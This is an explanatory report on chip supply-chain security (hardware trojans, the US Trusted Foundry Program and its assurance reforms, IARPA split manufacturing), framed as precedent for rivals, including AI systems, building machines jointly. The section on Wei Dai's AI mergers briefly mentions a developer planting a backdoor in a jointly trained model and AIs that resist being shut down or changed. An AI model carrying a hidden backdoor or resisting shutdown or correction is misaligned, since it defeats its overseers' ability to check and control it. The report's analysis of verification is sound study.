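# Split manufacturing and trusted foundries as precedents for jointly built computing systems

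## Chip making, hardware trojans and machines built by more than one party

Split manufacturing and trusted foundries are two ways to make computer chips without relying entirely on the factory's honesty. A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, and a trusted foundry is one whose premises, staff and procedures a government has vetted and accredited. Split manufacturing divides the work on each chip between an advanced foundry the buyer does not trust and a simpler one it does, so that the advanced foundry never sees all the wiring. Both approaches date from the 2000s, when chip buyers, including the US Defense Department, began to worry that someone in a distant factory might copy or sabotage a design. Researchers have since worked on other remedies, including electrical tests, microscope images of finished chips and cryptographic checks on what a chip computes.

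A similar worry arises when rivals, whether states, companies or AI systems, build a computing system together, because each has reason to suspect what the other puts into it. Nobody has much experience with such projects, but chip buyers have experience with machines that come partly from people they distrust. Their record includes costs and failures as well as designs.

### From specification to tested chip

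A chip begins as a specification, a document stating what the chip must do, how fast and on how much power. Engineers at a design company then write code that describes how data moves through the chip on each tick of its clock. They usually license some blocks of the design, such as memories, from outside suppliers. Software turns the code into a netlist, a list of the chip's gates and the wires that connect them. A gate is a small circuit that performs one logical operation, such as AND.

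More software then places every gate and draws the wires. The result is the layout, a layer-by-layer geometric drawing of the chip. Designers assemble most of it from standard cells, ready-made blocks such as a single logic gate.

The designer sends the layout to the foundry, which reshapes small features so that they print correctly and adds bits of metal to keep the layers flat. The foundry then has each layer made into a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for that layer. Because of these adjustments, even an honest foundry's masks differ a little from the designer's layout. Machines project the patterns one after another onto a wafer, a disc of silicon with room for many copies of the chip. The transistors come first, at the bottom, in what engineers call the front end of the process. Metal wiring follows in numbered layers joined by small vertical links, and the upper layers belong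 to the back end.

A packaging company cuts up the wafer and mounts each chip in a case with contacts. A test company feeds in signals and compares the outputs with the expected ones. Testers look for defects such as a broken wire, but they have no list of unordered functions to check for.

| Step | Who does the work | What they hold |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Buyer or design company | The intended behavior |
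| Netlist | Design company, with outside suppliers of blocks | The design company has every gate and wire; each supplier knows its own block |
| Layout | Design company | The complete drawing |
| Masks | Foundry or a specialist mask maker | The complete drawing, after adjustment |
| Wafer | Foundry | The complete drawing and the chips themselves |
| Packaging | Packaging company, often abroad | Chips, without the drawing |
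| Test | Test company, often abroad | Chips, test signals and expected answers |

Perez and Pagliarini (2020) say in *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* that the probability that every party involved in producing a modern chip is trustworthy is close to zero in practice. The foundry is in the strongest position of any outsider because it receives the whole layout and can easily reconstruct the netlist from it.

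Most design companies would still have no alternative. They own no advanced foundry, which Perez and Pagliarini attribute to the rising cost and complexity of manufacturing. A new plant costs billions of dollars up front, and each process node, a generation of chip-making technology named for a length such as 28 nm (smaller is newer), requires further investment. An owner can recover that money only by keeping the plant busy, and few designers sell enough chips to do so. A foundry can pool orders from many customers, but each customer must give it the complete drawing of the chip.

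### Triggers, payloads and the reference design

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip. It usually has a trigger, which is circuitry that responds to a rare condition, and a payload, which is the harmful effect that follows.

Suppose a chip controls the lock on a device. One wire inside the chip, called UNLOCK, carries a 1 when the user has entered the right password and a 0 at all other times. An attacker at the foundry adds a few gates, called the trigger, that read 64 data lines and output a 1 only when those lines carry one particular pattern. The attacker then uses an OR gate to combine the trigger's output with UNLOCK, so that either the right password or the secret pattern opens the device. The unauthorized opening is called the payload.

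The addition is perhaps a hundred gates, on a chip that may contain billions of transistors. A tester who tried a billion random patterns every second would need about 585 years, on average, to hit the pattern that sets off the trojan. Until then, the chip passes its tests because it still does everything in the specification. Real designs vary. A trigger can count clock ticks, a payload can leak a key or permanently disable the chip, and some trojans have no trigger and act from the first day.

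Perez and Pagliarini expect most trojans to enter during manufacturing, because the foundry can use the layout to find the places to attack. In the example, the attacker had to pick out UNLOCK from millions of wires. A trojan can also enter through a licensed block, if the supplier hides a function in it before the design company receives it.

Buyers want confidentiality and integrity from everyone in this chain. Confidentiality means that the design stays secret, and integrity means that the product contains no unauthorized changes. Either can fail without the other. A foundry employee who copies a licensed block and sells it breaches confidentiality, even if every chip is made exactly as designed. A trojan in a chip whose design is public breaches only integrity.

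The available figures cover counterfeiting far more than sabotage. Perez and Pagliarini cite reported sales losses of about $100 billion a year from counterfeit electronics, and a rise of almost 30% in European seizures between 2011–2013 and 2014–2016. Counterfeits include recycled and relabeled parts, which don't require a dishonest foundry, so these figures don't measure how often anyone plants a trojan.

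Secrecy helps protect integrity somewhat. An attacker who cannot tell which wire is UNLOCK will have trouble targeting it, and split manufacturing relies on this. But an attacker who only wants to disable the chip may not need to know what most of the wires do. An accredited foundry should in principle protect both secrecy and integrity through control over people and premises. Comparing a finished chip with its drawing protects only integrity, and it may require the buyer to show the drawing to another party.

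Any such comparison needs a reference design, a description of the correct product that is assumed to contain nothing malicious. For a chip, this is normally the layout that the design company sent to the foundry. But if a supplier hid a trojan in a licensed block, the trojan is already in the layout. The foundry will reproduce it, and the inspector will find that the chip matches the layout perfectly.

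Research on dividing chips makes the same assumption. Some of it supposes an attacker who already has the full netlist. Perez and Pagliarini object that this would point to a traitor inside the design company, who could just as easily steal the entire layout, so splitting the chip would serve almost no purpose. Their survey therefore concentrates on attackers at the foundry who hold only the front end. That is a reasonable choice for a chip buyer, who has to trust somebody and may as well start with its own organization.

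### Two AIs that build a third

In all of this, one party decides what the chip should be and the others work to its order. Wei Dai (2008) considered parties on an equal footing in *trade or merge?*, a post sent on 16 July to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. Dai also wrote the b-money proposal that the bitcoin white paper cites. The post begins with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and contract enforcement, and they miss some deals because each knows things the other does not. If they merge, they avoid some of these costs but take on agency costs, the ongoing expense of getting managers and employees to serve the owners' interests.

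Dai argued that two AIs might escape the agency costs by creating a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals. They could then transfer all their information and physical assets to it. Nobody would have to supervise the new AI afterwards, because it would pursue the goals its makers had agreed on. They would have to verify this only once, while building it. Dai thought that any society of AIs might end up merging voluntarily into a single agent for this reason.

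The verification method came from Tim Freeman, who had proposed a way for an AI to prove which program it runs. The AI builds a replacement for itself while the other party watches, then hands its resources to the replacement and shuts down. Dai was already thinking about that problem, and *Timeline of Wei Dai publications* lists a thread by Dai called "prove your source code" two days before Dai's post proposing the merger. In 2009, on the web forum LessWrong, Dai observed that Freeman's procedure would also work for a merger if both AIs shut down and handed over their resources. Dai named the underlying technique "secure joint construction".

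The procedure for a merger runs as follows:

1. The two AIs bargain until they agree on a program for the new machine.
2. They build the machine together, and each monitors the work to make sure that the machine really runs that program.
3. Each transfers its resources to the machine.
4. The two original AIs shut down.

In the third step, whoever transfers resources first appears to take a risk. Dai proposed programming the new machine to remove that risk. If B withholds its resources, the machine acts exactly as A would have acted alone, and if A withholds its resources, the machine acts exactly as B would have. It carries out the joint plan only when both have transferred their resources, so neither loses anything by transferring early.

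Dai also reduced the idea to a small game. Each player submits a program to a construction service, which builds one machine for every distinct program it receives. The players can then let a machine make their moves in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both cheat. If they submit the same program, and it cooperates only when everyone has handed over control, neither gains by backing out. This reasoning holds in the game because the construction service always builds exactly what the players ordered, but a foundry does not guarantee that.

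The proposal depends on Dai's parenthetical remark that checking a new AI during its construction "seems much easier" than verifying the code of an existing one. The post gives no argument for this, but a simple one is available. The owner of a running machine controls what a visitor sees, and can display one program while running another. If two parties build a machine together from scratch and both watch every part go in, neither has an opportunity to hide anything.

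An observer can watch a technician fit a processor into its socket and learn nothing about a hundred extra gates that someone added at the foundry a year earlier. To observe the whole construction, the two parties would have to trace each chip back through packaging, wafer and masks to the layout and its licensed blocks, or find a way to do without this. Chip buyers have faced a version of this problem for about twenty years, because they also want confidence in something they cannot fully watch being made. Their results are probably the best available evidence on how much easier the checking is.

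Keeping the design secret matters less here than it does to a chip buyer, because both parties agreed to the design and know it. Their harder problem is reaching that agreement, as Dai (2008) found two months later in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*. Suppose one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples, and each scores 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favorite item and 0 otherwise. A merged AI that maximized the sum of the scores would put everything behind whichever goal had the slightly better chance. The AI with the other goal can foresee this and will refuse to merge. It would accept something close to a coin toss between the goals, but an agent that follows standard decision theory never strictly prefers a coin toss to the better of its two outcomes.

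Different beliefs can have the same effect. In Dai's second example, two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Trying a combination costs $1, which would bring 2 units of value if spent elsewhere, and the contents are worth 3 units. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination. On its own, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from a try and goes ahead. A merged AI with averaged beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units from a try, and leave the safe alone. Both original AIs therefore decline to merge.

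A later LessWrong post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, describes a different kind of obstacle. An AI that lets people shut it down or change it apparently could not merge with one that does not, so people outside the agreement have a stake in the design. A foundry's customer does not face these problems, because the foundry has no say in what the chip is for.

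A chip buyer trusts its own designers from the start, whereas each party in secure joint construction trusts only itself. Dai suggested that a trusted third party might verify the rewriting when minds cannot merge but can rewrite themselves. Dai also saw that as groups combined in this way, fewer would remain, and the last two would have no third party to verify their rewriting.

The second is what the inspectors compare the product with. Chip buyers have a layout that is complete before manufacturing begins. Dai's two AIs have an agreed program, which serves the same purpose as long as both can read it and tell what the machine will do. Developers who train an AI model together can agree on the data and the procedure in advance, but the numbers that make up the model come only from training. If one developer plants a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a chosen input triggers, the others have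 no correct version of the model to compare it with.

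## The United States Trusted Foundry Program, from 2004 to now

A chip buyer can also vet the people who make the chip instead of examining the finished chip. The US government has done this since 2004, when the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's codemaking and codebreaking service, began the Trusted Foundry Program. It relies on security clearances, guarded premises and long contracts.

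### The IBM contract and the rule on custom chips

The department worried about supply as well as sabotage. It orders chips in small numbers and to unusual designs, and sometimes needs parts too old for any commercial customer to want. Foundries make money from long production runs for consumer electronics, and most are in Asia. According to GAO's *Trusted Defense Microelectronics* (2015), testimony from the audit office of Congress, the department has very little influence on that market. It responded by contracting annually with IBM for government-wide access to the company's most advanced manufacturing.

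An early Trusted Foundry Program web page describes a joint effort that the NSA ran through its Trusted Access Program Office. That office now works with the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), the Defense Department agency that accredits suppliers. According to DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*, the office arranges production in small and large volumes, lets several customers share a wafer, and keeps a library of standard design blocks.

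DMEA accredited many suppliers besides IBM. The early web page lists 49, and GAO counted 64 in August 2014. Chen and Shen's *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms* reports a more recent list of 83. Most of these suppliers do work such as design, packaging or testing rather than run an advanced foundry. Of the 64 suppliers in 2014, only IBM offered leading-edge technology that met the department's needs.

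In November 2012 the Department of Defense began requiring accredited suppliers for some chips under DoD Instruction 5200.44. The instruction applies to national security systems and other critical military and intelligence systems, according to the department's *Report on Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014), which Congress had requested. Any chip in those systems that is designed, made or tailored for a specific military use must come from an accredited supplier. The rule does not cover off-the-shelf processors and memory chips. The department reissued the instruction in February 2024 as *Protection of Mission Critical Functions to Achieve Trusted Systems and Networks*.

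### What accreditation checks

DMEA defines trust as confidence that comes from assessing the integrity of the people and processes behind a chip. An accredited supplier must keep an unbroken chain of custody, a record of who held the chips or the design at every step. It must pose no reasonable threat of a break in supply. It must also prevent tampering and protect the chips from anyone who tries to work out their functions or weaknesses. DMEA accredits eight kinds of service, from design and mask making to packaging and testing, and a supplier may be accredited for only some of them.

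The process includes security clearances for the site and its staff. The government grants a clearance after a background investigation if it judges that it can trust the person or company with secrets. Category 1A is the highest level, according to the trade magazine Defense and Munitions.

In the earlier example, an attacker at the foundry added a hundred gates so that a secret pattern would unlock a device. At an accredited foundry, that attacker would need a clearance or would have to get past colleagues who have one, and the custody records might show who had handled the masks. These measures make the attack harder, but accreditation does not involve opening a chip and comparing it with the layout. If a cleared engineer succeeded, the altered chip would still carry the program's approval.

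Coleman (2023), in *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort*, reached much the same conclusion on behalf of 27 experts. Victoria Coleman, then chief scientist of the Air Force, chaired the panel. In the panel's view, the program protects classified information from unauthorized access, but it assumes that good commercial practice is enough to ensure integrity and does not verify it. The panel thought it reasonable to assume that cleared staff had not subverted production, but impossible to prove.

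### Three changes of owner

The government vetted IBM but could not oblige it to stay in the business. In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, an American-based company that belonged to an investment arm of the Abu Dhabi government, and it completed the transfer in July 2015. IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take the plants, which Coleman cited as a sign of how harsh the economics of chip making are. (Coleman's slides date the Trusted Foundry arrangement from this sale, though the program was already ten years old.)

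GAO blamed the department for leaving itself dependent on one company. The Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers, had warned in 2005 that the department had no overall vision of its future chip needs. The department nevertheless kept relying on that company for a decade, and then faced decisions that could delay weapons programs and raise their costs.

The government kept the arrangement going under the new owner. *Accredited Suppliers* (Trusted Foundry Program, 2017) lists GlobalFoundries' plant in Vermont, which IBM used to own. In 2023 the department signed a 10-year contract with GlobalFoundries worth up to $3.1 billion. That averages at most $310 million a year, while GAO says a leading-edge plant can cost several billion dollars a year. The department's own orders therefore could not keep a modern plant running, and it pays instead for access to a commercial one.

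GlobalFoundries sold IBM's former plant in East Fishkill, New York, to onsemi, an American chip company. DMEA accredited the plant in Category 1A under onsemi, as reported in I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024).

On 31 July 2026 IonQ, a quantum computer developer, completed its purchase of SkyWater Technology, whose Minnesota plant first received accreditation in 2010. SkyWater makes chips for several of IonQ's competitors. It will remain a Category 1A trusted foundry, according to the trade publication Quantum Computing Report.

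Two members of the Federal Trade Commission, which reviews mergers, disagreed about the sale. In *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2026) saw two short-term risks, that IonQ could delay or refuse its rivals' orders and that it would gain access to the technical secrets they had given SkyWater. Switching foundries could take a rival many months, even if another was available. Semafor's *Pentagon loses pressure campaign to restrict quantum merger* reports that the commission's staff spent months negotiating terms under which IonQ would have kept the foundry open to competitors, walled off their confidential information and accepted an outside monitor. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, had pressed for the guarantee of access.

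Meador (2026), in *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, opposed any conditions because SkyWater had reported only eight customers at the end of 2025, other foundries could do the work, and customers could protect themselves by contract. Meador also thought IonQ had good reason to keep SkyWater neutral, since a foundry that serves everyone is valuable while nobody knows which kind of quantum computer will succeed. The commission cleared the sale without conditions.

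Accreditation does little to help these competitors, because it covers a plant's ability to keep the US government's secrets, which usually don't include a commercial rival's design. Parties that build a system together in a plant that one of them owns would need something closer to the wall and the monitor that IonQ avoided.

### The lag behind commercial foundries

In 2017 the most advanced process at any accredited foundry was 32 nm, while commercial foundries were already making 10 nm chips. On 31 March 2023 DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12 nm process, which the company runs at its plant in Malta, New York. Evertiq reported the plant's accreditation in *US DoD accredits GF's fab in New York*. By then the best commercial chips were at 3 nm. Accredited technology had advanced about two generations in six years and commercial technology about three, so the gap had widened.

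Coleman's panel found no plan to accredit anything more advanced than 12 nm, and 12 nm still appears to be the limit in 2026, while commercial foundries have reached 2 nm. The department has pursued newer technology through prototype programs. *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Intel completed one on its 18A process, roughly the same generation as 2 nm. Completing the program brings the department closer to using such a plant but does not accredit it.

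Because of the rule on custom chips, this lag became a problem for the military's satellite navigation receivers. Ordinary GPS signals are easy to jam or fake, so the armed forces wanted receivers for a stronger, encrypted signal. The receivers had to be small and use little power, and no accredited foundry offered a process that could meet those requirements. The program office asked for relief from the rule, and the department refused. The office then analyzed how it could manage the risks of using a commercial foundry, and the department approved that approach as a pilot. Getting access took more than two years in total.

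Export law was a separate obstacle because it restricts who may see the design of a military product. The receiver program left the military features out of what the foundry received and added them after manufacture. The State Department then ruled that the chips, as manufactured, did not fall under the arms-export rules. Withholding the military features prevents the foundry from leaking them, but it can still tamper with the rest of the chip, and whoever adds the features later must be trustworthy.

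### The 2023 review

By 2020 the department had begun work on an alternative called quantifiable assurance, in which it would assess a chip's integrity using design and production data instead of relying on vetted staff. It told its Inspector General that it could not plan a transition until someone had proved the new method at least as protective as the trusted foundry. In July 2022 a congressional committee objected that no security model is easy to prove and that the department was setting an insurmountable hurdle. The objection was fair, because nobody had proved that the trusted foundry worked either. The committee asked the Air Force's chief scientist for an independent review.

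Coleman assembled 27 people from government, the defense industry, chip companies and universities. They met four times, heard briefings, some classified, and published conclusions they all agreed on. Several members worked for companies with a stake in those conclusions. Microsoft, which led the department's main pilot of quantifiable assurance, and Intel, which made two of the pilot's three chips, each had an employee on the panel. GlobalFoundries and DMEA briefed the panel but had no members on it. The panel's makeup is a reason for some caution about its preference for commercial plants, though it also included NSA and national laboratory staff, who had no commercial products to sell.

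The panel found that the department makes the vast majority of its chip purchases outside the trusted supply chain. Most chips in military equipment are commercial products, and programs order custom ones only as a last resort. A policy limited to custom chips therefore does not cover most military electronics.

The panel also rated the risk at each stage of a custom chip's life, given the protections available at the time:

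| Stage | Risk of alteration | Risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | Depends on the program |
| Verification of the design | Medium to high | Depends on the program |
| Mask making | Medium to low | Low |
| Wafer fabrication | Medium to low | Low |
| Packaging | High | Medium to high |
| Testing of finished chips | High | Medium to high |
| Configuration and software | High | Depends on the program |

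Mask making and wafer fabrication ranked as the safest stages, although past efforts had concentrated on them. Coleman recommended that new money go first to design, packaging, testing and configuration. The department also generally has more influence over these stages, because its contractors do much of the work or can set conditions for it.

This contradicts Perez and Pagliarini, who expect most trojans to enter during manufacturing. They consider what a foundry could do, given that it holds the complete layout. The panel judged that an adversary would find it extremely difficult to change the device or the process undetected in a modern plant, where machines move the wafers and software records small variations at every step. If a lone employee altered a mask, the change would probably show up in those records.

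But the foundry operates the machines and keeps the records, so if its management, or a government that controls it, wanted to add a trojan, the attacker would also control the monitoring system. The slides do not distinguish this case from that of a dishonest employee, so their rating of wafer fabrication is more persuasive when the adversary is one engineer than when it is the foundry's owner. Rivals who build a machine together would have to plan for a dishonest owner. The rating also applies mainly to digital chips at 12 nm or newer, and is much less informative about the older plants that make many military parts.

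### Checking the data

Modern foundries already record their work in great detail because small deviations reduce the share of good chips. Under quantifiable assurance, the government would inspect those records independently. Coleman gave several examples of what inspectors might look for. If a batch of wafers stops for several hours without explanation, someone may have had time to tamper with it. Inspectors should ask about differences in how a foundry treats military and commercial batches. Production records can show whether a foundry made more chips than the customer ordered, perhaps to sell the surplus. Designers can also place the gates and wires in ways that make later additions harder to hide.

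These checks protect a chip's integrity and supply better than its secrecy. They can also track a chip through design and production, whereas the trusted foundry concentrates on fabrication. The panel expected them to work well in automated plants, where clearances and escorts are costly and add little protection, but to be of little use in old plants that produce few digital records.

The main trial was a program called Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes. BAE Systems designed two chips for it, one of them a processor for use in space, and Raytheon designed a radio component. Intel made two of the three chips and GlobalFoundries made the third. Design began in November 2021 and fabrication finished in May 2023. The contractors and foundries delivered the data the government had asked for, all of which already existed in normal production except the country of origin. Reviewers found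 inconsistencies, gaps and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data.

The trial had limits that Coleman's panel set out at some length:

- It tested only the lowest of three planned levels of assurance, and did not cover packaging, which the panel considered a high-risk stage.
- Each company delivered its data in its own format, and staff did much of the compiling by hand.
- Some suppliers of licensed blocks let only named individuals see their material, and some makers of design software required a confidentiality agreement before anyone could look at the software's output.
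- Reviewers mostly examined one kind of record at a time. They had no automated way to compare, for example, the list of licensed blocks with the floor plan of the chip.
- The evaluation of the manufacturing data was still unfinished when the panel reported.

The navigation receiver program had a worse version of the licensing problem. It required contractors to hand over all their design information, but the files lacked important licensed blocks because of disputes over data rights, so government reviewers could not fully rebuild the design and verify it themselves. An incomplete reference design is a weak basis for comparison, even if the foundry's records are perfect.

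The panel supported the method but called its name a misnomer, since assurance "cannot be measured or quantified". The slides do not explain why, but to estimate the probability that a chip contains a trojan, an analyst would need to know how often attackers try to insert one and how often the checks catch them. Nobody has reliable figures for either. In the trial, reviewers gave every threat the same weight because they had no estimates of likelihood or harm. An analyst can use a strange delay in the production log as a reason to inspect a batch more closely, but cannot calculate from a clean log that a chip is, for example, 99% likely to be safe.

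The two conclusions are compatible, because inspectors can use data to decide where to look and what to reject without quantifying the remaining risk. But without a number for that risk, nobody can set a threshold and declare a chip safe once it passes. Someone has to judge how much evidence is enough, and the panel found that the department had not yet offered guidance on how much risk is tolerable.

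Coleman contrasted the trusted foundry, which relies on people, with quantifiable assurance, which relies on data. But the data come from the foundry. A dishonest foundry would have to invent records that agree across thousands of machines and steps, which is much harder than keeping quiet, but the government would still depend on the party it is checking, and on that party's willingness to share data at all. This dependence matters more to rivals than it did to the panel. The panel preferred to combine the methods, using data checks for integrity and clearances for classified work. Estimates of the cost of adding classified handling to a commercial plant ranged from $200 million to $5 billion, and the panel did not find them credible without further analysis.

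### From quantifiable to evidence-based assurance

A law for the 2020 fiscal year required new supply chain standards by 1 January 2021, but work on the transition began only in July 2020. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Department of Defense's Transition From a Trusted Foundry Model* (2022) found the standards still unfinished. Officials blamed the late start, the pandemic and the departure of key staff.

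The department wanted the NSA to lead the effort jointly with a Navy engineering center and to analyze possible threats, but the NSA declined in April 2021 because it could not expand its capacity in time. In 2023 Coleman's panel found the equivalent of fewer than four full-time people assigned to the pilot programs, although many more worked on chip assurance in general.

The Department of Defense's next major policy, Instruction 5200.50, *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), took effect on 27 June 2025. It allows the armed services and other parts of the department to meet their needs through accredited suppliers, "evidence-based assurance", or other risk-based methods that the head of the organization approves. They must still buy custom chips from accredited suppliers when these are available, in line with Instruction 5200.44.

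The word "quantifiable" does not appear in the new instruction. Evidence-based assurance means justified confidence based on a logical evaluation of evidence and data, which is close to what the panel thought achievable. Under the instruction, using an accredited supplier counts as one piece of evidence about a chip, and DMEA bases its decision to accredit a supplier on evidence-based assurance of the supplier's people and processes. A program office can therefore treat supplier vetting as only part of its case for a chip.

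On 25 August 2026, the NSA published detailed guidance for custom chips, consisting of a catalog of threats and a set of practices for the lowest level of assurance. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance* lists both, alongside reports on programmable chips that go back to 2022. According to Rambus, a company that sells security designs for chips, the new practices cover threats from the first requirements to delivery. Programs must still use accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver, and should add checks wherever part of the work happens outside the accredited chain. The guidance deals mainly with single chips and leaves packages that combine several of them largely for later.

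### What counts as success

The program partly succeeded at supplying chips. IBM and then GlobalFoundries served the government, a small customer that the market would probably have neglected, but the government often had to accept older technology or find a way around the rule. It is harder for outsiders to judge how well the program kept secrets, because the government would have good reason to classify a serious leak.

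It is even harder to establish whether the program has prevented sabotage. No one appears to have publicly confirmed a hardware trojan inserted into a real product by any foundry, accredited or not. The best-known disputes concern other stages of production. In 2012 Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods reported a backdoor in an Actel programmable chip with military uses. The manufacturer said the feature was an internal test facility, disabled in the chips it shipped. Either way, the feature came from the company's own design, not from a foundry. In 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to Supermicro's server boards. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, US and British officials said they had no reason to doubt the denials, and Bloomberg stood by its story. That allegation concerned circuit board assembly, which takes place after the chips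 are made.

The absence of confirmed cases is not very reassuring, because trojans are hard to find and anyone who found one might not publish it. A trojan with a rare trigger passes normal tests, and the microscope methods that could reveal one usually destroy the chip. A company might stay silent to protect its reputation, and an intelligence agency might do so to watch the attacker or keep its detection methods secret. Coleman's panel heard classified briefings on threats, and its public slides include no actual case.

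The lack of publicly reported trojans may be only weak evidence that none exist. Suppose, for illustration, that ten trojans had gone into real products and that each had an independent 5% chance of being discovered and published. The chance that the public would hear of none is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Someone who began with even odds between ten trojans and no trojans would still put the chance of ten at about 37% after not hearing of any. If each trojan had a 50% chance of being discovered and published, the same lack of reports would make ten trojans very unlikely. The strength of the evidence depends on how hard anyone has looked, and the public has no good estimate of that.

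The record also doesn't show whether accredited foundries are more secure than others. Most military chips come from outside the program, and no foundry trojans have been publicly reported in those either. Vetting may have deterred attackers, or there may have been none to deter. Coleman's panel supported the second possibility when it observed that malicious attackers would find almost everything else an easier target than a modern chip plant. A fairer test would be to plant harmless trojans in chips and count how many the inspectors find.

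## Split manufacturing in the IARPA program

The Defense Department trusted its accredited foundries, but commercial foundries had better technology. Around 2006, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford sent DARPA, the department's research agency, a white paper that proposed using both kinds of foundry to make the same chip. A commercial foundry would make the transistors, and a trusted one would add the upper wiring. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, later took up the idea. Perez and Pagliarini credit its program with much of the research that followed.

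### The 2011 plan

IARPA presented its Trusted Integrated Chips program to possible contractors in July 2011. In *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)*, program manager Polla (2011) asked for chips as fast as the best commercial ones, with nearly 100% assurance that they contained no malicious circuitry. Work would begin at 130 nm and move toward 22 nm over four years. IARPA's draft solicitation that October, the *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC) Program Broad Agency Announcement* (2011), allowed five years.

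The government would arrange production at both foundries. Sandia National Laboratories, a government research center, would coordinate the designs, and several teams would share each wafer. IARPA's *Trusted Integrated Chips (TIC)* lists seven prime contractors, including Carnegie Mellon, Cornell, Stanford and Northrop Grumman.

Polla described the offshore foundry's output as raw material. With only the transistors and one or two layers of metal, that foundry would have trouble telling which gate drives a wire such as UNLOCK, even though it makes that gate. Polla also expected that any gates the foundry added would either be found or get no power, since the trusted foundry would supply the rest of the wiring. The protection against added gates weakens if the offshore foundry makes several metal layers, because it can then connect extra gates to their neighbors itself.

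In a stricter version, the offshore foundry would make a uniform grid of transistors, and the trusted foundry would add the wiring that determines the grid's entire function. The grid would reveal nothing about the design, and inspectors could easily spot an irregular patch. Polla warned, however, that chips built this way would perform significantly worse.

### Where to cut and how to join

The process runs as follows:

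1. The designer draws one layout that obeys both foundries' rules, then divides it into a front-end file and a back-end file.
2. The advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest metal layers, using 15 to 25 masks by Polla's count. It stops after a metal layer and covers the wafer with a protective film.
3. The trusted foundry receives the wafers, inspects them and cleans them.
4. It lines up its own masks with the pattern already on the wafer.
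5. It adds the remaining metal layers, using one to eight masks, and the finished wafers go on to testing and packaging.

The designer can split the chip between the two foundries only directly above a layer of wires. Modern foundries etch holes and trenches into a layer of insulation and fill both with copper in a single step. Each trench becomes a wire, and each hole becomes a via, a vertical link to the wire below. A via and the wire above it are therefore one piece of copper, and one foundry has to make both. The second foundry therefore makes the vias that land on the first foundry's top layer of wires.

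The second foundry's machines place those vias by finding marks that the first foundry left on the wafer and aligning each new pattern to them. The marks must be in a form that the machines can read, and the wafer must be flat enough for the whole pattern to be in focus. Nenni (2019), in *Physical Design for Secure Split Manufacturing of ICs*, lists alignment, focus, materials and the inspection of arriving wafers among the things the two foundries must coordinate. Nenni considers these problems daunting but solvable.

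Even a well-aligned via can land slightly off center, so foundries require a margin of metal around it, called the enclosure. Perez and Pagliarini give a rule for whether two foundries' processes fit together, which they take from the Carnegie Mellon team:

minimum wire width at the first foundry ≥ minimum via width at the second + 2 × minimum enclosure at the second

Suppose the second foundry's smallest via is 100 nm wide and needs 15 nm of metal on each side. The via can land only on wires at least 100 + 2 × 15 = 130 nm wide. Suppose the first foundry's thinnest wires are 65 nm wide on the lowest metal layer and 140 nm wide on the fourth, roughly as in a 45 nm process. A cut after the fourth layer meets this minimum with 10 nm to spare. A cut after the first layer fails because the wires there are only half the required width.

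The designer could widen each wire where a via lands, but this leaves less room for other wires. Perez and Pagliarini warn that if the two technologies differ greatly, the wiring may not fit at all. Newer processes also have intricate rules about the shapes of vias and the ends of wires, so two foundries can satisfy the inequality and still be incompatible.

A low cut hides more because the lower layers carry many of the short wires between neighboring gates. The offshore foundry sees almost none of the connections between gates if the cut comes after the first metal layer, but many of them if it comes after the fourth. Researchers disagree about how well the foundry can guess the hidden connections.

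But the lower layers also have the finest wires. According to Polla, the first metal layer is as fine as the process allows, the middle layers are about 1.5 times coarser, and the top layers are at least twice as coarse. If the second foundry takes over near the bottom, it therefore needs nearly the same equipment as the first. A buyer whose trusted foundry had that equipment would have little reason to use the offshore one.

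A low cut may also pass through ready-made blocks, since standard cells usually occupy two metal layers and memories four or five. Designers must redraw any block that the cut divides. They can't do this with some licensed blocks, because the supplier gives them only an outline and has the foundry fill in the details. Perez and Pagliarini don't expect suppliers to start selling blocks in two parts any time soon.

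### The test chips

The Carnegie Mellon team split the fabrication of 130 nm chips at a very low level, after the first metal layer, and reported a negligible effect on performance and area (Vaidyanathan, Das and colleagues, 2014, *Building trusted ICs using split fabrication*).

Perez and Pagliarini describe two more 130 nm designs from the same group. GlobalFoundries in Singapore was the untrusted foundry, and IBM's plant in Burlington, Vermont, was the trusted one. The first design was a small memory for image processing. The ten chips the team measured ran at the same clock speed as a conventional version made entirely in Singapore, with 75% of its area and 88% of its power consumption. These savings are not a benefit of the split, because they came from a better memory layout method that the team had not used for the conventional version. The second design was a digital-to-analog converter,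 and its split and conventional versions differed by no more than the measurement noise.

The experiment showed that two foundries could combine their work on a chip, but not whether an older trusted plant could finish a much newer wafer, because IBM could already make chips much finer than 130 nm. GlobalFoundries then took over IBM's plants, which put both halves of the process under one owner. Split manufacturing protects a design only while the two foundries keep their halves apart, and the buyer may have no say in who owns the foundries.

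Hill and colleagues (2013), at Cornell, used split manufacturing for a programmable chip that works without a central clock. Programmable chips suit this method because the customer sets their function after delivery, so neither foundry has to know it. Otero and colleagues (2015), from the same group, used this design in later work that included a 65 nm split chip. They also devised ways to disguise the layout, but tested them only in simulation.

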